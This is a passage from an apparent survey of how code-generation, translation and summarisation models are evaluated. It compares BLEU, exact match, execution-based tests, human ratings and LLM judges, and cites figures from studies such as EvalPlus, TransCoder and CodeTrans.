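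Running the code also shows how a translation failed, which a BLEU score does not. With greedy decoding, 39.1% of TransCoder's translations from C++ to Java failed, and most of these (27.2% of all translations) did not compile. From Java to Python, 31.8% stopped with a runtime error and 17.7% ran out of time. Developers can use this kind of information to fix errors, and so can models. When Kowalczuk and colleagues gave Codestral the error messages and failed tests from its own translations and let it try once more, its success rate rose from 56.29% to 70.33%.

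Translation suits this approach particularly well because the source program already defines the right behaviour, and running it on a new input produces a new expected result. For most other programming tasks, somebody has to decide what the code should do and write tests for it. Rozière and colleagues generated tests from source programs on a large scale to select training examples. They used EvoSuite, a tool that generates tests for Java, and converted the inputs and expected results into Python and C++. To check the strength of the tests, they planted small faults in the Java functions and kept only sets of tests that detected more than 90% of them. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026) used the original programs to judge eleven translation systems and found defective translations from every one, including 86 that the systems' own checks had accepted.

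Even so, "the same behaviour" sometimes needs interpretation. Python's function for writing a number in binary puts `0b` in front of the digits, but Java's does not. Zheng and colleagues adjusted the tests in HumanEval-X to allow for such differences. They also withheld the description of each function from the model, since it could otherwise have solved the problem from the description without translating anything.

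Running the code is often the main measure in current research on translation. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations*, judge success by HumanEval-X's tests and report CodeBLEU only as a supplement.

### What execution tests leave out

Unfinished code and code from large projects are hard to run, which narrows what these benchmarks cover. Lachaux and colleagues tested only standalone functions, which need no surrounding object. These made up about half of the C++ and Python functions in their training data but only 15% of the Java ones. Many benchmarks have no tests. Another, built from GeeksforGeeks programs, has them for only 568 of its 948 cases, according to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Technique* (2026).

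A correct translation can also fail because of the test setup. *Beyond Translation Accuracy* (2026) calls these cases false failures. Its annotators inspected 150 failed translations by GPT-4o for causes outside the code, such as compiler settings, missing links to libraries and badly converted tests.

Kowalczuk and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not score style or speed. Running the code can at least measure speed, and *TRACE* (2026) does so with stress tests that reveal differences in running time and memory use.

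The most serious limit is that tests cover only a sample of a program's behaviour. An `area` function that adds width and height passes if the only test input is a 2-by-2 square. The problem grows with the size of the program. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), finished translations passed only about 62% to 92% of tests the system had not seen.

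### EvalPlus

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, measured how much having too few tests can distort comparisons between code generation models. Their system, EvalPlus, asked ChatGPT for about 30 varied inputs per HumanEval problem, then altered these automatically to produce many more, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. This raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764.1. A model's code had to agree with a reference solution on all of them.

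One HumanEval problem is to return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's answer sorted them correctly but converted the result to a Python set, which does not preserve order. With the small numbers in the original tests, such as 2, 3 and 4, the elements happened to come out in order. An added test with 6, 8 and 1 exposed the mistake.

The scores below are for one greedy answer per problem:

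| Model | Original tests | With added tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |
| CodeLlama, 34 billion parameters | 51.8% | 42.7% |

On the original tests, ChatGPT solved as many problems as WizardCoder-CodeLlama and three more than Phind-CodeLlama. With the added tests, it fell behind both, trailing Phind-CodeLlama by six problems. Liu and colleagues also found faults in 18 of the 164 original reference solutions. One solution, meant to check dates, rejected 31 December because it was missing a pair of brackets.

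This result is from 2023, and newer models have replaced the ones in the table, so the size of the drops may not carry over. The choice of tests matters more than their number. Liu and colleagues selected about 16 tests per problem that lowered the scores almost as much as the full set, to 78.0% for GPT-4 and 65.2% for ChatGPT.

Weak tests can understate the benefit of a training change as well as overstate it. Phind-CodeLlama, a fine-tuned version of CodeLlama, led the 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama by 19.5 points on the original tests and by 24.4 with the added ones. The lead grew because the original tests had passed proportionally more faulty code from the weaker model.

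## The case for asking readers and users

People read summaries, and they read, change and build on code. On the third view, a model's output is good if it helps them do these things. Tests cannot show whether a function is easy to follow, and they do not apply to summaries, which cannot be run. Comparing output with a reference is informative only if the reference is good.

Many reference summaries are poor. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had programmers rate summaries of long Java and Python functions from 1 to 5. The original developers' comments averaged 2.97 for how fully they covered the Java code, while the summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo averaged 4.68. Three of the four other models also scored higher than the developers. If those comments were used as references, a training change could raise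 GPT-4-turbo's BLEU score by making its summaries worse.

*A Human Study of Comprehension and Code Summarization* (Stapleton, Gambhir and colleagues, 2020) describes a Java method that copies the fields of one entry into another. The developer's comment was "begin UML doc". A reader can tell what the method does from a model's comment, "copy the contents of this entry into another", but that comment has a BLEU score of 0.

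### Ratings and preferences

The simplest way to consult readers is to show them the code with a summary and ask them to score the summary. Studies usually ask separately about content adequacy (whether the summary has the information a reader needs), conciseness and fluency. Separate scores help show what a training change did, since a model can learn to write smoother sentences that leave out as much as before. Modern models rarely write clumsy English, so Crupi and colleagues widened fluency to include understandability. They reserved the top score for summaries that a reader could follow without specialist knowledge.

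These studies vary widely in size. *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (Mastropaolo, Di Penta and colleagues, 2024) reuses a dataset by Roy and colleagues with 6,253 evaluations from 226 people. Each person received six Java methods with six summaries apiece and did not know which summary the developer had written. The study in *EditSum* (2023) is more typical of papers that propose a new model. Ten volunteers each spent an hour scoring summaries from 0 to 2, with two raters per summary.

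Raters can also compare two outputs and choose the better one. This works well for evaluating a training change, because the old and new models can answer the same question and the raters do not have to agree on what a score of 4 means. But a preference does not show how large the difference is, or whether either output is any good.

### Comprehension tasks

A rating records a reader's opinion of a summary. To test whether the summary helps, researchers can give people a task that requires understanding the code, showing one group the code with the summary and another group the code alone. The difference in their results shows how much the summary helped.

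Stapleton and colleagues instead compared summaries written by developers with summaries from a neural network. They showed 45 students and professional developers ten Java methods each, with one kind of summary or the other, and asked three open questions about each method. One question was what would happen if the program read its data with half the buffer length. Four graders scored the answers from 1 to 5. Participants also wrote a missing method for a data structure, using the summaries as a guide, and hidden tests checked the code.

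Across 1,100 answers to the comprehension questions, people with human-written summaries averaged 3.52 and people with machine-written ones averaged 3.40. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.029), although the test treated the answers as independent even though each person gave many of them. The time taken did not differ significantly. Since nobody worked without a summary, the experiment cannot show whether the machine-written ones were better than no summary at all.

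The participants also rated the summaries. Their ratings did not differ detectably between the two kinds, and did not correlate with how well people had understood the code. This is a problem for anyone who relies on ratings, because readers may not know which summaries help them.

In contrast, *COMCAT* (2024) reports that fifteen students and fifteen professionals found code easier to understand with its system's comments than with comments developers had written. The disadvantage Stapleton and colleagues measured therefore applies to the model they used and may not hold for later ones.

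### Suggestions in an editor

Code completion lets researchers observe programmers doing their own work. The acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept. Retention is the share of accepted text that remains after a set time, so it also reflects suggestions that programmers accepted but soon deleted.

Both depend on more than the model. An editor that shows only its most confident suggestions will usually have a higher acceptance rate, even if the model hasn't changed. To isolate the effect of a training change, a company would have to assign users at random to the old or new model and keep the rest of the editor the same.

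### SIDE

All these methods need people, so researchers have looked for cheaper substitutes. One is SIDE, a small model that Mastropaolo and colleagues trained to score how well a summary fits the code without using a reference summary.

They started from MPNet, a language model that can turn a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. They then trained it on triplets, each with a Java method, a suitable summary and an unsuitable one. For the Java version of `area`, these could be "Compute the area of a rectangle" and "Close the database connection". This is contrastive training: it moves the embedding of the method towards that of the suitable summary and away from the other. The standard loss for one triplet is:

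```
loss = max(0, d(code, suitable) − d(code, unsuitable) + margin)
```

Here d is the distance between two embeddings. The loss reaches zero once the suitable summary is closer to the code than the unsuitable one by at least the margin. After training, the SIDE score of a new summary is the cosine similarity (from −1 to 1) between its embedding and the code's.

Mastropaolo and colleagues used the developers' own comments on 164,923 methods from CodeSearchNet as suitable summaries, and randomly chosen comments from other methods as unsuitable ones. Such mismatches are easy to spot, so they added harder cases by using comments from inside the same method that described less than a quarter of its statements. They could do this for only 24,951 methods, and adding these cases made almost no difference to the results.

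Of the metrics compared, SIDE had the strongest relationship with the human ratings in Roy and colleagues' dataset. In one example, the developer's comment said only that the method was not yet documented, while a model's summary described the method well. SIDE gave that summary 0.91, close to the human raters' 0.88 out of 1. It also made mistakes, such as giving 0.87 to a correct but very general summary that the raters considered poor.

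SIDE avoids comparing a summary with one bad comment, but it learned from the comments in CodeSearchNet what a suitable summary is. A model that learns the patterns in those comments, as CodeBERT may have done, could therefore score higher on SIDE as well as on BLEU without its summaries being any more informative to readers.

### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge needs no special training. In *Can Large Language Models Serve as Evaluators for Code Summarization?*, Wu, Wan and colleagues (2024) told a model to act as a code reviewer, code author, code editor or systems analyst and to rate one quality of a summary at a time, from 0 to 4. Their prompt instructs the model to read the code, compare it with the summary and assign a score, and can include examples that people have already scored. The best version's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.82 with human ratings, even without a reference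 summary.

A reference summary can show the judge what the code is for, but it can lead the judge to mark down a good summary for differing from a bad comment. *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation* (2025) found that asking a language model for a rating worked just as well without a reference, and that the ratings did not favour longer or shorter summaries. When judging code, however, an earlier judge cited by Crupi and colleagues, ICE-Score, usually did worse without a reference solution.

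For completion, *DevBench* (2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to score relevance and helpfulness, each from 0 to 5. The judge is not told which model wrote the code and comes from a different company than the models under test. On 450 completions that three people also scored, the rank correlation between its scores and their average was 0.81. Its scores still differed greatly from theirs on 50 of the 450.

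### Judging whether code is correct

Crupi and colleagues tested eight models as judges: three sizes each of DeepSeek Coder and CodeLlama, plus GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. They gave the judges a description and a function to classify as correct or incorrect, then compared the verdicts with test results. The 2,686 functions were written by developers or by the same eight models.

GPT-4-turbo was the best judge overall, but it agreed only weakly with the tests. Its Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python.

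| GPT-4-turbo's verdict "correct" | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that passed the tests | 72% | 46% |
| Functions that failed the tests | 50% | 35% |

These error rates would hide most of a real improvement. If a training change raised the share of correct Java functions by ten points and the error rates stayed the same, the share that GPT-4-turbo accepts would rise by only 2.2 points. The same gain in Python would raise it by 1.1 points.

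Crupi and colleagues also examined a sample of the mistakes made by all eight judges. When a judge accepted a faulty function, the most common reason (37%) was that it had missed a bug, such as a missing check for null values. In another 32% of cases it lacked information about the surrounding code, and in 27% the description was ambiguous. When a judge rejected a correct function, the most common reason (33%) was that it criticised statements that were not in the code or said that something was missing when it was there.

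A further experiment used two altered copies of each of 332 functions that both GPT models had correctly accepted. One copy had a bug, and the other did the same thing as the original in a slightly different way, for example with a `while` loop instead of a `for` loop. GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of the faulty Python copies, but also 36% of the correct ones. A judge that makes such errors could penalise a model for a change of style.

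As a judge, GPT-4-turbo overrated its own code slightly more than other models' code, but the effect was negligible. It was stricter with code written by developers, accepting only 53% of their Java functions, all of which passed the tests, compared with 72% of passing Java functions overall. Part of this gap may be due to difficulty, since the developers' functions include solutions to problems that the models could not solve.

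### Judging summaries

For summaries, Crupi and colleagues instead used programmers' ratings as the standard of comparison. Nine programmers rated 1,163 summaries of 198 functions, with three raters for each summary. The summaries came from the original developers and from five of the models, which also acted as judges. Crupi and colleagues left out DeepSeek Coder because its models returned no usable verdict on more than half of the summaries.

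Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance and negative for systematic disagreement. On content adequacy, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median human score was 0.58 for Java and 0.63 for Python. The CodeLlama models were not useful as judges, and two of them gave nearly every Java summary a 4. GPT-4-turbo did not favour its own summaries.

It also ranked the sources of the Java summaries by adequacy in the same order as people did, except that it swapped the bottom two. For a claim of improvement, this ranking matters more than the score of any one summary. It correctly ordered two CodeLlama models whose human averages were only 0.12 points apart, although one such success could be luck.

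In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about what judges are good at. They had two people score 150 outputs for each of three tasks. The best judging method for each task correlated with the human scores at 0.81 for translation, 0.69 for code generation and only 0.26 for summarisation. Many of the models had explained the code step by step instead of summarising it, and the judges seldom detected this. Such a judge could therefore miss the harm done by a training change that made a model more long-winded.

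Two differences in design may explain part of the conflict. Wang and colleagues showed the reference to the human raters but not to the LLM judges. They also checked the judges' verdicts on code against human opinion, while Crupi and colleagues checked them against tests, which can reveal a bug that both a judge and a human reader overlook.

Wang and colleagues also asked judges to choose between two outputs. The verdict often changed with the order of the outputs, so a study that uses preferences should at least run each comparison in both orders.

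### Newer judges

GPT-4-turbo is an old model, and a better one might judge better. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, tested this on Crupi and colleagues' summaries, using the same prompt. They also calculated how well each human rater agreed with the other two, which gives a fair standard for the model judges. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for Java and then Python.

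| Rater | Content adequacy | Conciseness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human against the others | 0.84 / 0.75 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.52 / 0.56 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 / 0.63 | 0.45 / 0.32 | 0.22 / 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.59 / 0.57 | 0.15 / 0.38 | 0.26 / 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.49 / 0.54 | 0.24 / 0.44 | 0.21 / 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 / 0.46 | −0.01 / 0.21 | 0.29 / 0.29 |

The newer models were no better overall, and all of them fell short of a human rater. Two systems in which several agents judge together did not consistently improve results either. Human disagreement does not explain the shortfall, because Claude Opus 4.8 reached only 0.68 on the Java summaries to which all three people gave the same adequacy score.

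On the few summaries where all three raters disagreed about adequacy, GPT-4-turbo appeared to do better than people. He and colleagues replaced GPT-4-turbo with a human rater and found a lead of similar size. Selecting summaries on which certain raters disagree makes those raters look unreliable and almost anyone else look better.

These results do not prove that newer models understand summaries less well. He and colleagues reused a prompt that Crupi and colleagues had developed by trial and error on older models. The low conciseness scores may also reflect a stricter standard. People gave nearly every summary high marks for conciseness, and alpha is lower when a judge is consistently harsher, even if it ranks the summaries sensibly.

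### What the approach costs

Human studies are slow to repeat. Stapleton and colleagues needed 45 people for 45 to 75 minutes each to detect a difference of 0.12 points on a five-point scale. A group comparing five versions of a model would need many more people, or more code for the same people, because each person can be tested on a function only once.

Raters also disagree. Crupi and colleagues planned to use Roy and colleagues' ratings but found an alpha of only about 0.2 for content adequacy. With their own raters and detailed written guidelines, alpha was 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python. Guidelines can remove confusion about the scale, but some disagreement comes from readers' different needs. A newcomer to a project may need an explanation that its maintainer finds tedious. Supporters of asking readers can accept this disagreement, but an average score then doesn't describe any particular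 reader.

LLM judges are fast and cheap, but their scores depend on details unrelated to the output. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) lists the choice of model, the task format and the prompt. When Crupi and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo the same instructions as the human raters, its agreement with the raters on the conciseness of Python summaries fell from 0.36 to 0.03. Yet the review *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026) includes a study that used an LLM judge without comparing it with people.

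A judge can also change between two measurements. If a company updates or withdraws the model behind it, old and new scores are no longer comparable. For example, agreement on Java conciseness dropped from 0.45 with GPT-4-turbo to −0.01 with GPT-5.5. Researchers can guard against this by keeping the earlier code model's outputs and having the new judge score them along with the newer model's. They can also use a judge with downloadable weights, which nobody can alter remotely, but they would first have to find one that agrees with people better than CodeLlama did.

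## Translation: whether similarity scores track correct behaviour

Translation is the best of the three tasks for checking similarity metrics, because researchers can run the translated function and the original and compare their results. CodeTrans, the translation dataset in CodeXGLUE, does not allow this check. Its selection of functions also favours translations that resemble the input code.

### The making of CodeTrans

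Lu and colleagues took functions from the open-source projects Lucene (a search library), POI (a library for reading and writing Microsoft Office files), JGit (a Java version of Git) and Antlr (a parser generator). Developers wrote all four in Java and later ported them to C#. Lu and colleagues paired functions that had identical signatures and belonged to classes with the same or similar names, in the same or similar folders. They removed duplicates, functions with several possible matches, functions with empty bodies or no data flow, and pairs that shared fewer tokens than a third of the function's length. This left 11,800 pairs, from which they randomly drew 500 for development and 1,000 for testing. The dataset does not include tests to run on the translated code.

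Each of these choices favours surface resemblance. Developers who port a project have good reason to keep its structure, because later changes are then easier to carry over. The search for identical signatures finds only the functions they kept most faithfully. If they reorganised a class to suit C#, its functions probably have no match and are excluded.

The rule about shared tokens has the most direct effect. It makes some sense as a filter, because functions that share little text may not do the same thing. But it also removes correct translations that look different from their source, such as a C# function that replaces a long Java loop with one library call.

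Because the split is random, the test functions come from the same projects as the training functions. Lu and colleagues' example is the constructor of Lucene's `PersianCharFilterFactory` class, which raises an error if it receives unknown parameters. In the C# version, `Map` becomes `IDictionary` and `!args.isEmpty()` becomes `args.Count > 0`. Lucene has many factory classes whose constructors make the same check, so a model that has seen a few of them needs to change little more than the class name. Removing exact duplicates does not remove these near-duplicates. The model learns how these developers port code, which would help finish porting Lucene but may be of little use for another company's software.

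The best system, which started from CodeBERT, reproduced the developers' C# exactly for 59.0% of the Java functions. TransCoder, tested on solutions to programming problems, matched the reference at most 24.7% of the time. The comparison is rough because the models and languages differ, but a system can match the reference nearly 60% of the time only when the reference is very predictable.

### Returning the input unchanged

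A similarity score is easier to interpret alongside the score for copying the input unchanged. On CodeTrans, submitting the original Java code as the C# translation scores 18.54 BLEU, and submitting C# as Java scores 18.69. Neither produces any exact matches. A system can therefore score about 18.5 BLEU without translating anything. The CodeBERT system scores far higher, at 79.92 for Java to C#, so shared syntax alone does not explain its score.

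*Summarize and Generate to Back-translate* (Ahmad, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022) includes an accidental copy baseline. The team was training PLBART, a model pre-trained to restore damaged code and text, to translate between Java and Python without paired examples. They used the standard method, back-translation, in which a model translates a function into the other language and then learns to recover the original from the result. PLBART had only ever generated output in the language of its input, so it copied the function at both steps. The copies scored 31.2 BLEU from Java to Python and 31.7 from Python to Java, with CodeBLEU scores of 36.6 and 32.1, but none passed the tests. A second system, which described the Java code in English and then generated Python from the description, was also useless, with one function in 464 correct, but it scored only 7.6 BLEU, about a quarter of the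 copies' score.

Copying does even better in code repair, CodeXGLUE's task of fixing bugs in Java functions. For functions of up to 50 tokens, returning the faulty code unchanged scores 78.06 BLEU. The system that started from CodeBERT scored 77.42, although it reproduced the developer's correction exactly in 16.4% of cases. The two other trained systems also scored below the copy. For functions of 51 to 100 tokens, the CodeBERT system scored slightly higher than the copy, 91.07 against 90.91. On the shorter functions, a training change that made a model edit the code less could raise its BLEU score while it fixed fewer bugs. Lu and colleagues used exact match, on which an unchanged copy scores zero, as the headline metric for repair.

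### TransCoder in six directions

Lachaux and colleagues measured both resemblance and behaviour for TransCoder. These are its results with greedy decoding:

| Direction | Exact match | BLEU | Computational accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C++ | 24.7 | 97.0 | 80.9 |
| C++ to Java | 3.1 | 85.4 | 60.9 |
| C++ to Python | 6.7 | 70.1 | 44.5 |
| Java to Python | 3.7 | 68.1 | 35.0 |
| Python to C++ | 4.9 | 65.4 | 32.2 |
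| Python to Java | 0.8 | 64.6 | 24.7 |

In the table reported by Lachaux and colleagues, the six translation directions rank in the same order by BLEU as by computational accuracy, and the Pearson correlation between the two columns is 0.98. This suggests that the two metrics correlate well, although Lachaux and colleagues concluded that they do not.

The table is much stronger evidence against exact match. C++ to Java ranks fifth of the six on that measure but second on both others. Only 3.1% of those translations were identical to the reference, while 60.9% worked.

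How much accuracy rises with each point of BLEU varies between language pairs. BLEU is 5.5 points higher for C++-to-Python translation than for Python-to-Java, and accuracy is 19.8 points higher, or 3.6 points for each point of BLEU. C++-to-Java translation scores another 15.3 points higher on BLEU and 16.4 points higher on accuracy, which is roughly one for one. A reader who knows only that BLEU rose by two points therefore cannot tell how many more functions work. Even with a near-perfect BLEU score of 97.0, 19.1% of Java-to-C++ translations failed.

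BLEU and accuracy rank the translation directions in the same order only in the figures published in 2020. Ahmad and colleagues cite later figures from TransCoder's code repository, where accuracy from Java to Python is 46.9% instead of 35.0%. That would put it above C++ to Python, unless that figure has changed too. Accuracy depends on the test setup, and here it rose by almost twelve points while the reported BLEU score stayed at 68.1.

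Similar syntax can also explain why the two scores agree. C++ and Java have similar syntax, so translating between them is easier and the output shares more tokens with the reference. Both scores rise even though the model is the same. A claim of improvement compares two models translating in the same direction, so differences in syntax between language pairs can't explain any agreement there.

### Comparing models in the same direction

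Ahmad and colleagues eventually got PLBART to translate by sending the code through an English summary for the first 200 steps of back-translation. From Java to Python, PLBART passed the tests on 188 of 464 functions and TransCoder passed on 218. BLEU also favoured TransCoder, by 68.1 to 64.2. The paper's exact-match results conflict. PLBART produced more translations identical to the reference in one count (24 to 17) but had a lower exact-match rate in the main results (2.8% to 3.7%), so it is unclear whether exact match favoured the worse model.

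The experiments with PLBART alone are more useful, because they show how each metric changes when only the training changes. One experiment replaced functions from GitHub with solutions from two programming-contest sites. The other used the English summaries to create translated pairs, and compared preparing the pairs in advance with producing them during training.

| Training change | Direction | BLEU | CodeBLEU | Computational accuracy |
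|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code → contest solutions | Java to Python | 64.2 → 65.6 | 63.4 → 64.7 | 40.4 → 50.9 |
| | Python to Java | 64.1 → 65.1 | 65.9 → 68.5 | 31.9 → 46.5 |
| Pairs prepared in advance → pairs produced during training | Java to Python | 60.5 → 64.2 | 61.1 → 63.4 | 41.9 → 40.4 |
| | Python to Java | 62.6 → 64.1 | 65.9 → 65.9 | 32.0 → 31.9 |

With the contest solutions, BLEU rose by only 1.4 and 1.0 points, while accuracy rose by 10.5 and 14.6. Ahmad and colleagues attribute this to fewer type errors, such as using text where Python needs a whole number. Correcting such an error may change only a token or two. Some of the gain may come from the match between training and test material, since the test functions also solve textbook programming problems. The gain may therefore be smaller on ordinary software.

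Producing the pairs during training raised BLEU for Java-to-Python translation by 3.7 points, but accuracy fell by 1.5 points, or about seven functions. With one training run per version, a difference that small could easily be chance. Judged by BLEU alone, this change would seem more than twice as valuable as the contest solutions, although there is no sign that it helped the model translate correctly.

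One of PLBART's mistakes shows why a translation can score high on similarity and still fail most of its tests. The Java function counts how many rows of a table are in order, and one of its loops runs backwards from the last column. PLBART wrote `range(c - 1)`, which counts upwards, instead of `range(c - 1, 0, -1)`. The rest of the code is right, but the translation passed only two of its ten tests.

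Similarity scores can also exaggerate a difference. In *Syntax and Domain Aware Model for Unsupervised Program Translation*, Liu, Li and Zhang (2023) trained a model, SDA-Trans, to use the code's syntax tree. It learned from about 0.4 million Python and Java functions, compared with over 700 million functions for TransCoder. SDA-Trans's pre-training included no C++.

| Direction | BLEU, TransCoder / SDA-Trans | Gap | Accuracy, TransCoder / SDA-Trans | Gap |
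|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java to Python | 68.1 / 66.8 | 1.3 | 60.0 / 58.1 | 1.9 |
| Python to Java | 64.6 / 64.0 | 0.6 | 44.3 / 42.6 | 1.7 |
| Java to C++ | 97.0 / 83.4 | 13.6 | 86.9 / 84.7 | 2.2 |
| C++ to Java | 85.4 / 77.7 | 7.7 | 70.0 / 66.3 | 3.7 |
| Python to C++ | 65.4 / 61.9 | 3.5 | 44.4 / 41.2 | 3.2 |
| C++ to Python | 70.1 / 60.8 | 9.3 | 58.3 / 55.4 | 2.9 |

Liu and colleagues say that SDA-Trans is much closer to TransCoder in accuracy than in BLEU, and conclude that its programs mostly work even though they look less like the reference. This holds for three of the four directions that involve C++, but barely for the fourth, Python to C++. Between Java and Python, the accuracy gap is slightly larger than the BLEU gap. The comparison is also uneven, because the BLEU scores are for a single greedy translation while the accuracy figures come from a beam search with five candidates,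 which can help a weaker model catch up. Even so, from Java to C++, SDA-Trans trailed TransCoder by 13.6 points in BLEU but only 2.2 points in accuracy.

In the same experiments, two models ranked in opposite orders on BLEU and accuracy. Liu and colleagues retrained TransCoder on their own small dataset and fine-tuned another model, CodeT5, on a few hundred paired functions from GeeksforGeeks, the website that also supplied the test functions. From Python to Java, CodeT5 had the higher BLEU score, 53.4 against 49.8, but its accuracy was 5.8%, compared with 30.0% for the retrained TransCoder. Unlike the retrained TransCoder, CodeT5 had been trained on the site's Java solutions. It probably learned what such solutions look like without learning to translate, in which case its higher BLEU score came from imitating the reference.

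Such reversals were rare, however. Liu and colleagues' four models and six directions give 36 pairwise comparisons, and in 35 of them the model with the higher BLEU score was also more accurate. In most comparisons, one model was far ahead. The BLEU gap was less than five points in only five, including the reversal.

Exact match was a much worse guide to correct behaviour. In translation from C++ to Java, TransCoder was the most accurate of the four models but had the fewest exact matches (3.1%). Even CodeT5, with an accuracy of 19.9%, had more (5.2%).

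### Checking the scores against programmers' judgement

Tran, Tran and colleagues (2019) compared BLEU with a programmer's ratings in *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?*, published before computational accuracy was introduced. They used 34,209 pairs of Java and C# methods from nine ported projects, including the four later used in CodeTrans. For each translation model, a developer with more than eight years' experience in both languages compared the model's C# with the reference for 375 randomly chosen methods. The developer scored each translation from 0 (useless) to 4 (does the same thing and is ready to use), with the scores in between depending largely on whether the developer would be willing to repair the code.

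The rank correlation between BLEU and the developer's scores was 0.523 and 0.570 for two statistical models and 0.658 for a neural one, an average of 0.583. Some of the disagreement arose because BLEU penalised correct code that was written differently from the reference. One translation used a counting loop where the reference iterated over the elements directly, and it received full marks from the developer but a BLEU score of only 0.4 out of 1. Part of that loss came from a missing space, which turned `IsSimilar (` into a single token. By contrast, a constructor with a misplaced brace scored 0.673 even though it did not compile.

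These correlations describe individual methods, so Tran and colleagues also compared whole models, pairing a model with an artificial one that shuffled its output. BLEU ignores where matching runs of tokens appear, so shuffling blocks of code can leave the score unchanged. The two models had identical average BLEU scores, but the developer's ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, averaged 0.88 for the original and 0.62 for the shuffled version. Equal BLEU scores therefore don't guarantee equal quality, but this comparison gives little evidence of how often real models differ in this way, because a competent model wouldn't produce code like `public bool } String name )`.

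Tran and colleagues proposed a replacement, RUBY, which compares graphs of the dependencies within each program. If it cannot build the graphs, it compares syntax trees, and if that fails, it compares the text. RUBY's average correlation with the developer's scores was 0.775. The graph comparison alone reached 0.82 to 0.93, but it worked for only 75 to 239 of the 375 methods, depending on the model. It needs code that is already in fairly good shape, so it works least often on the worst translations. All of these results depend on one person's judgement.

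Evtikhiev and colleagues studied how large a lead in BLEU must be before people agree with it. The task was generating code from a written description, using 472 short Python problems from CoNaLa, a dataset of Stack Overflow questions. Sixteen programmers rated the answers of five models from 0 to 4, with about 4.5 ratings per answer. Five models were too few for the analysis, so the researchers created artificial ones by replacing between 1% and 30% of a model's worst answers with the best ones available, or its best answers with the worst. This gave them 81 models to compare in pairs. They counted a lead as significant if it held in at least 95% of 1,000 random resamplings of the problems.

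| Difference in BLEU between two models | Pairs | Pairs where the raters disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Not significant | 427 | 85.5% |
| Significant, under 2 points | 187 | 2.7% |
| Significant, 2 to 5 points | 747 | 15.1% |
| Significant, 5 to 10 points | 890 | 12.0% |
| Significant, 10 points or more | 1,070 | 0.6% |

Evtikhiev and colleagues recommend a difference of at least five points on this dataset before claiming that one model is better. That threshold is too low for BLEU. Raters still disagreed with 12% of the leads between five and ten points, and among leads above two points, only those of ten or more met the 95% standard. Significant leads under two points also met it, but about two thirds of all differences that small were not significant. Evtikhiev and colleagues set the threshold at two points for their second dataset, which asks for Python classes describing cards from the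 game Hearthstone. BLEU also fell short of the standard there, since raters disagreed with 27.3% of its significant leads of four points or more.

BLEU was even less reliable when it found no significant difference between two models, because the raters usually did find one. Two of the real models had almost the same BLEU score on CoNaLa, 33.0 for OpenAI's Codex and 33.1 for a version of TranX, but the raters gave Codex 59.9 out of 100 and TranX 40.1. TranX had trained on CoNaLa, while Codex had seen only three examples in its prompt. As with CodeT5, the model that had learned the collection's style got a higher BLEU score than the quality of its answers justified.

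These thresholds may not carry over to translation. An English description leaves more choices open than a source program does, so correct answers should vary more and similarity scores should be less reliable than in translation. The artificial models are also unusually regular, because their makers used the raters' scores to decide which answers to swap. Even so, CodeBERT's lead over the code version of RoBERTa on CodeTrans was well short of the recommended five BLEU points, at 2.46 from Java to C# and 0.15 from C# to Java.

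### Easy and hard translations

An average score also does not show which kinds of translation have improved. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Translation* (Jiao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) sorts translations into four levels of difficulty. At the token level, the model only has to swap keywords or type names. At the syntactic level, it has to rewrite a construction that has a different form in the other language. At the library level, it has to know the equivalent function in the other language's libraries, and at the algorithm level, it has to solve the problem in another way.

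The models Jiao and colleagues tested did well on the first two levels but struggled with the library and algorithm levels. Existing benchmarks consisted mostly of easy translations, so a good average could hide this weakness. They therefore built G-TransEval, a benchmark with unit tests and hand-picked translations at the library and algorithm levels.

Similarity scores track correctness better at the easy levels. When a translation only requires swapping keywords, it usually has one natural answer, and any departure from that answer is probably a mistake. An algorithm-level translation may have several good answers with little text in common. At the library level, a single wrong name can break a translation that otherwise matches the reference. For example, TransCoder translated Python's `min`, applied to a list, as Java's `Math.min`, which does not accept an array. A training change that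 taught the model the right library calls would correct many such functions but barely change BLEU. CodeTrans is particularly unsuited to detecting this improvement because its rule about shared tokens removes many of the pairs where the two languages need different code.

### What similarity can still tell

A large gap in BLEU is good evidence when nothing better is available. Liu and colleagues retrained SDA-Trans without its syntax component to find out which parts of the model mattered, but they reported only BLEU and exact match. BLEU for Java-to-Python translation fell from 66.8 to 58.5. The retrained TransCoder, which had the same training data and no syntax component, scored 57.0 on BLEU and was 13.3 points less accurate than the full SDA-Trans. It is therefore reasonable to think that SDA-Trans also produced many fewer working translations without the component. A one-point fall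 in BLEU would not support that conclusion.

BLEU can also help researchers notice that training has gone wrong, if they know the score for output that merely copies the input. For Java to Python, that score is about 31, so a model that scores near 31 may be copying its input. This check takes seconds and needs no compiler.

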